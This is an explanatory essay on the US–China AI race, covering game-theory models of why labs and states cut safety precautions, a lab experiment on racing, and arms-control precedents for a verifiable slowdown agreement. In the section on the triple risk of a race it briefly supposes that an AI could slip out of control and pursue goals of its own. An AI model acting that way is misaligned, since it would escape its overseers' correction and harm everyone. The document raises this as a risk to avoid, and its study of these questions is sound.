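People can support negotiations without assuming that the two governments trust each other. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and then joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only what each side can check from outside, such as the largest data centres. A later one could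 cover smaller sites once inspectors had better tools.

China may also have less to lose from a limit on frontier training than the word "race" implies, because the limit would hardly affect its plans to spread AI through the economy. In the United States, public pressure for a deal is becoming more organised. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow down AI.

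Even if talks failed, officials who had agreed on what counts as a serious incident would be better prepared for one, and engineers could start designing inspection methods without waiting for a treaty.

The objections to an agreement are also serious. Trump says he wants to win, Chinese officials regard American calls for restraint as an attempt to keep China behind, and labs in both countries could lose customers. An agreement could also do harm if only one side kept to it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI development might be easier to hide than a weapons programme, because data centres have innocent uses.

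Time may be the greatest obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on nuclear missiles, which satellites could already count. Governments can act faster if each announces its own restraint and continues as long as the other does. Both countries and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons this way in November 1958, without a treaty. The arrangement lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and set off a bomb the next day.

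## What race models and an experiment predict

When the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, each had to judge whether the others would hold back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when such restraint should last. Researchers have used it to build several models of an AI race, and two researchers have run an experiment in which people played a simple race for money. The models leave out most of politics, so they are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for forecasting what the US or Chinese government will do.

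Researchers solve the models by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

### Why a close rival leads a team to cut precautions

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team has a reason to skip some.

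In a two-team example, precautions run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the winner's level is the chance that its AI is safe. A team's speed is its ability minus its precautions, and the faster team wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Both know that team A's ability is 0.2 higher than team B's.

If A sets its precautions at 0.6, B can win by setting its own just below 0.4. Winning then has an expected value of almost 0.4 for B, while letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B overtakes. If A chooses 0.4 instead, B would have to go below 0.2 to win, and would gain nothing because letting A win is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A can therefore go no higher than 0.4 without B overtaking, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

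A's limit is its lead divided by B's hostility, meaning how much less B values A's safe win than its own:

| A's lead | B's hostility | A's highest precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know about one another's progress. A team that is unsure how close its rival is may keep some of its precautions, but it has a strong reason to drop them if it knows the rival is just behind.

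The model supports Dario Amodei's claim that a longer lead leaves more room for caution, but only if the lead is over the closest rival. For a leading American lab, that rival is usually another American lab.

### When two developers can slow down together

Teams in that model choose their precautions once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which makes a joint slowdown easier to keep. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this with two companies that can change speed at any time:

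1. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
2. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety researchers need two years to catch up with one year of development at full speed.
3. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that threshold a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both companies' profits for good.
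4. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the two companies are level and exactly at the safety threshold. They can both race at full speed, or both pace themselves by moving at speed g. The simplest case has a constant hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, whenever capability is above the threshold. If r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, and each company's profit today is 1, then:

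value of pacing together = 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

value of racing together = 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + hazard]

Pacing pays at least as well when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing, which means:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both companies race and by 5 per cent when both pace themselves. Racing is therefore worth the danger only if the hazard is smaller than the extra 5 percentage points of growth.

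This calculation compares what the companies earn when both do the same thing, so it doesn't test for equilibrium, since one company might gain by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh examine that possibility separately and find the same cutoff. Below the cutoff, a company that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so neither will agree to pace itself forever. Above it, the companies can keep to a slower pace if each expects any cheating to set off a race.

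Racing can also remain an equilibrium above that cutoff, up to a hazard of (1 − g)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the three regions are:

| Hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. Each would give up some growth but avoid the damage from its rival's progress. A company that slows down alone gives up the growth, still suffers the damage, and avoids the danger only until its rival catches up.

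Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. But the companies may not slow down if their models are already far beyond what safety researchers understand. A pause does not remove the danger from existing models, and a leader facing a long wait may prefer to keep racing and protect its lead.

### Hidden progress

Restraint is harder to maintain when labs can hide their newest models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a lab can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, it is too far behind to catch up.

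With the figures above and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 12 months |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |

Secrecy therefore matters most when companies think the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, could help by revealing progress before release.

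This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind can frighten a team into cutting precautions, while knowing whether the rival is keeping its promise lets the team keep its own. An inspector could in principle report only whether a lab had broken an agreed limit, without revealing how capable its models were.

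The cases give some support to both ideas. A rival lab that relied only on Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 would have underestimated how fast the company was moving. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example of news that a rival was close, though it may have affected what Sam Altman said more than how fast OpenAI moved.

Japan's Fifth Generation project fits neither model well. DARPA's leaders invoked the Japanese threat even though they thought Japan was behind. The models assume that players act on what they know, so they leave out officials who know the rival is weak and gain by suggesting otherwise.

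### From companies to governments

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking companies, and they say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which gives it more reason for restraint than a company has. But it may also care more about its rival's gains, which gives it more reason to race.

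Suppose each government thinks its rival's progress hurts it almost as much as its own progress helps, so that β is 0.29 and α is still 0.30. With g at 0.5, the cutoffs become 0.005 and 0.15. Both governments would then prefer a joint slowdown even if the danger were small, but racing would remain an equilibrium over almost the same range as before. The outcome would depend mostly on whether they trusted each other.

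Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states directly. Each of two states decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI. The states' choices depend on four things:

- how far ahead one state is
- how much better it is to win than to lose safely
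- how uncertain the technology is
- how bad it would be to lose control, compared with the benefit of a safe win.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. A threshold of 1.6 means that losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Assumptions | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
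| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if above 8.9. Between those figures, either outcome can last, as in the middle region for companies. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably put the cost well above 1.6, and would then see the race as a failure of trust.

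The result changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. With the other assumptions of the first row, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the pause gives the follower its best chance to overtake. This complicates the case for export controls, because a longer American lead could make Washington more willing to slow down but Beijing less willing.

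The threshold for a joint pause also depends on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A government may think the danger is smaller. At 5 per cent, the threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and lets it choose only once, so it can't represent elections, rival labs within a country or a gradual loss of trust.

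Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls from 2023, the first global AI safety summit that November, and President Biden's order on AI safety. That evidence is mixed, since President Trump later revoked the order. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

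### The triple risk of a race

None of these models includes an attack by one state on its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken by the rival and losing control of AI. Dung also co-wrote the two-state model, so the two papers are not fully independent.

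The danger of being overtaken is simple: at most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race.

War could become more likely in several ways. Armed forces might hand more decisions to AI, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Outsiders can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also strike first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would deliberately attack a nuclear-armed rival over software development that looked harmless. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

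Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI carries the danger of losing control of the technology. Racing takes time and staff away from work on alignment, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to share what they learn about safety. If the resulting AI pursued goals of its own, the country that built it would lose along with everyone else.

The main opposing argument, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, is that the United States should race now to build a healthy lead, then use some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the United States had built that lead, and that Washington would then use it for safety. They think the current administration has shown little interest in doing so. The White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence of interest, but it does not commit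 any lab to using part of its lead for safety.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, which fits general AI's small place in Beijing's plans. They add that American sales of H200 chips to China suggest Washington has not consistently raced either. They fear that talk of a race could start one. Among the possible remedies, they favour joint research on AI safety because it could help even if arms control failed.

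They show that racing is dangerous but do not estimate how likely each danger is. A government that expected a Chinese victory to be disastrous could accept that all three dangers are real and still decide racing was safer than slowing down.

### How much pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks why labs would race even when they share the danger. The model has three labs, each dividing its compute among serving customers, safety and research on more capable models. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, labs going at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

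Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. The answer is a cut in cumulative hazard of about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

0.25 (discounting) + 0.50 (shared danger) + 7.5 (the prize) ≈ 8.3

Discounting means that a lab values income less if it comes a month later. The part for shared danger arises because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard, so its delay improves safety less than a joint delay would. The prize is commercial leadership, which the first lab to arrive is more likely to win. If one rule slowed all three labs equally, none would lose its place, and they would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.25 points.

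| | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs race, but use 25% of compute for safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, the others choose freely | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, the same period lasts 69 months instead of 18. The 57 per cent figure may explain why a single lab's pause, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, achieves much less than a limit on every lab.

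Gan applies the model to the White House accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much compute goes into capability research. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but labs in the model respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. This result depends largely on how the model represents the accord. For example, the model includes no board committee that could hold back a dangerous release, and Gan accepts that it does not measure how well the audits would work.

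Gan also assumed the size of the prize rather than measuring it, supposing that racing labs would put half their compute into research and then setting the pull of the prize high enough to produce that choice. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the pressure to race falls from 8.3 to 1.7, and the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the extra risk from racing instead of 65 per cent. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

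The model covers labs, not states, but it offers a rough way to think about national priority status. If government support made arriving first twice as important, labs would put 95 per cent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. If arriving first mattered half as much, they would take 29.4 months. Labs that are already racing hard have little room to go faster, so in this model weaker competition would change the pace much more than stronger competition.

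The cases suggest that commercial rewards matter more to American labs than anything the government offers. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic feared losing its other customers far more than losing the military agreement. Beijing's plans offer little reward for reaching the frontier first, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still try to reach it, for commercial reasons and because of their founders' ambitions.

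### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. An Unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

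The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe this often:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

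Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but there was almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices in the race.

The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that one choice carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

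People chose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent risk group, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group. The differences between the risk groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

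In analyses the researchers had not planned, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The effect was smaller in the statistical model they had specified in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But the effect was significant in only one of the four main analyses that included race position, and only barely (p = 0.048). In two simpler analyses, the effect was reversed. Fear of falling behind is a plausible explanation for some of the choices, but the experiment does not establish it.

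The experiment shows even less about governments. The participants were individuals playing briefly for a small prize, whereas governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and voters, and can negotiate. The danger fell only on the winner, so the experiment could not test how people respond to a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. Every participant also faced a rival, so the experiment could not show whether competition made people less careful.

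### Shared danger

In the models of companies and states, players become more willing to slow down when they expect a disaster that would hurt all of them. Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of four leading American labs endorsed a slower pace, and their companies signed the White House accord.

Development did not visibly slow, however, and Trump rejected joint safety work with China. Fudenberg and Koh could explain this in two ways. Officials and lab leaders might still think the danger is too small to justify slowing down, or they might think it is large enough but not trust their rivals to slow down too. The models can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has measured the danger or what these officials and leaders privately believe about it.

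The two explanations call for different remedies. Better tests and honest incident reports could change leaders' minds if they underestimate the danger. If they don't trust each other, inspections would help more than further warnings, which will achieve little. Altman and Amodei have said publicly that the danger justifies a slower pace, so lack of trust is more likely to be what stops their companies from slowing down. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he considers racing less dangerous than they do, or winning more valuable.
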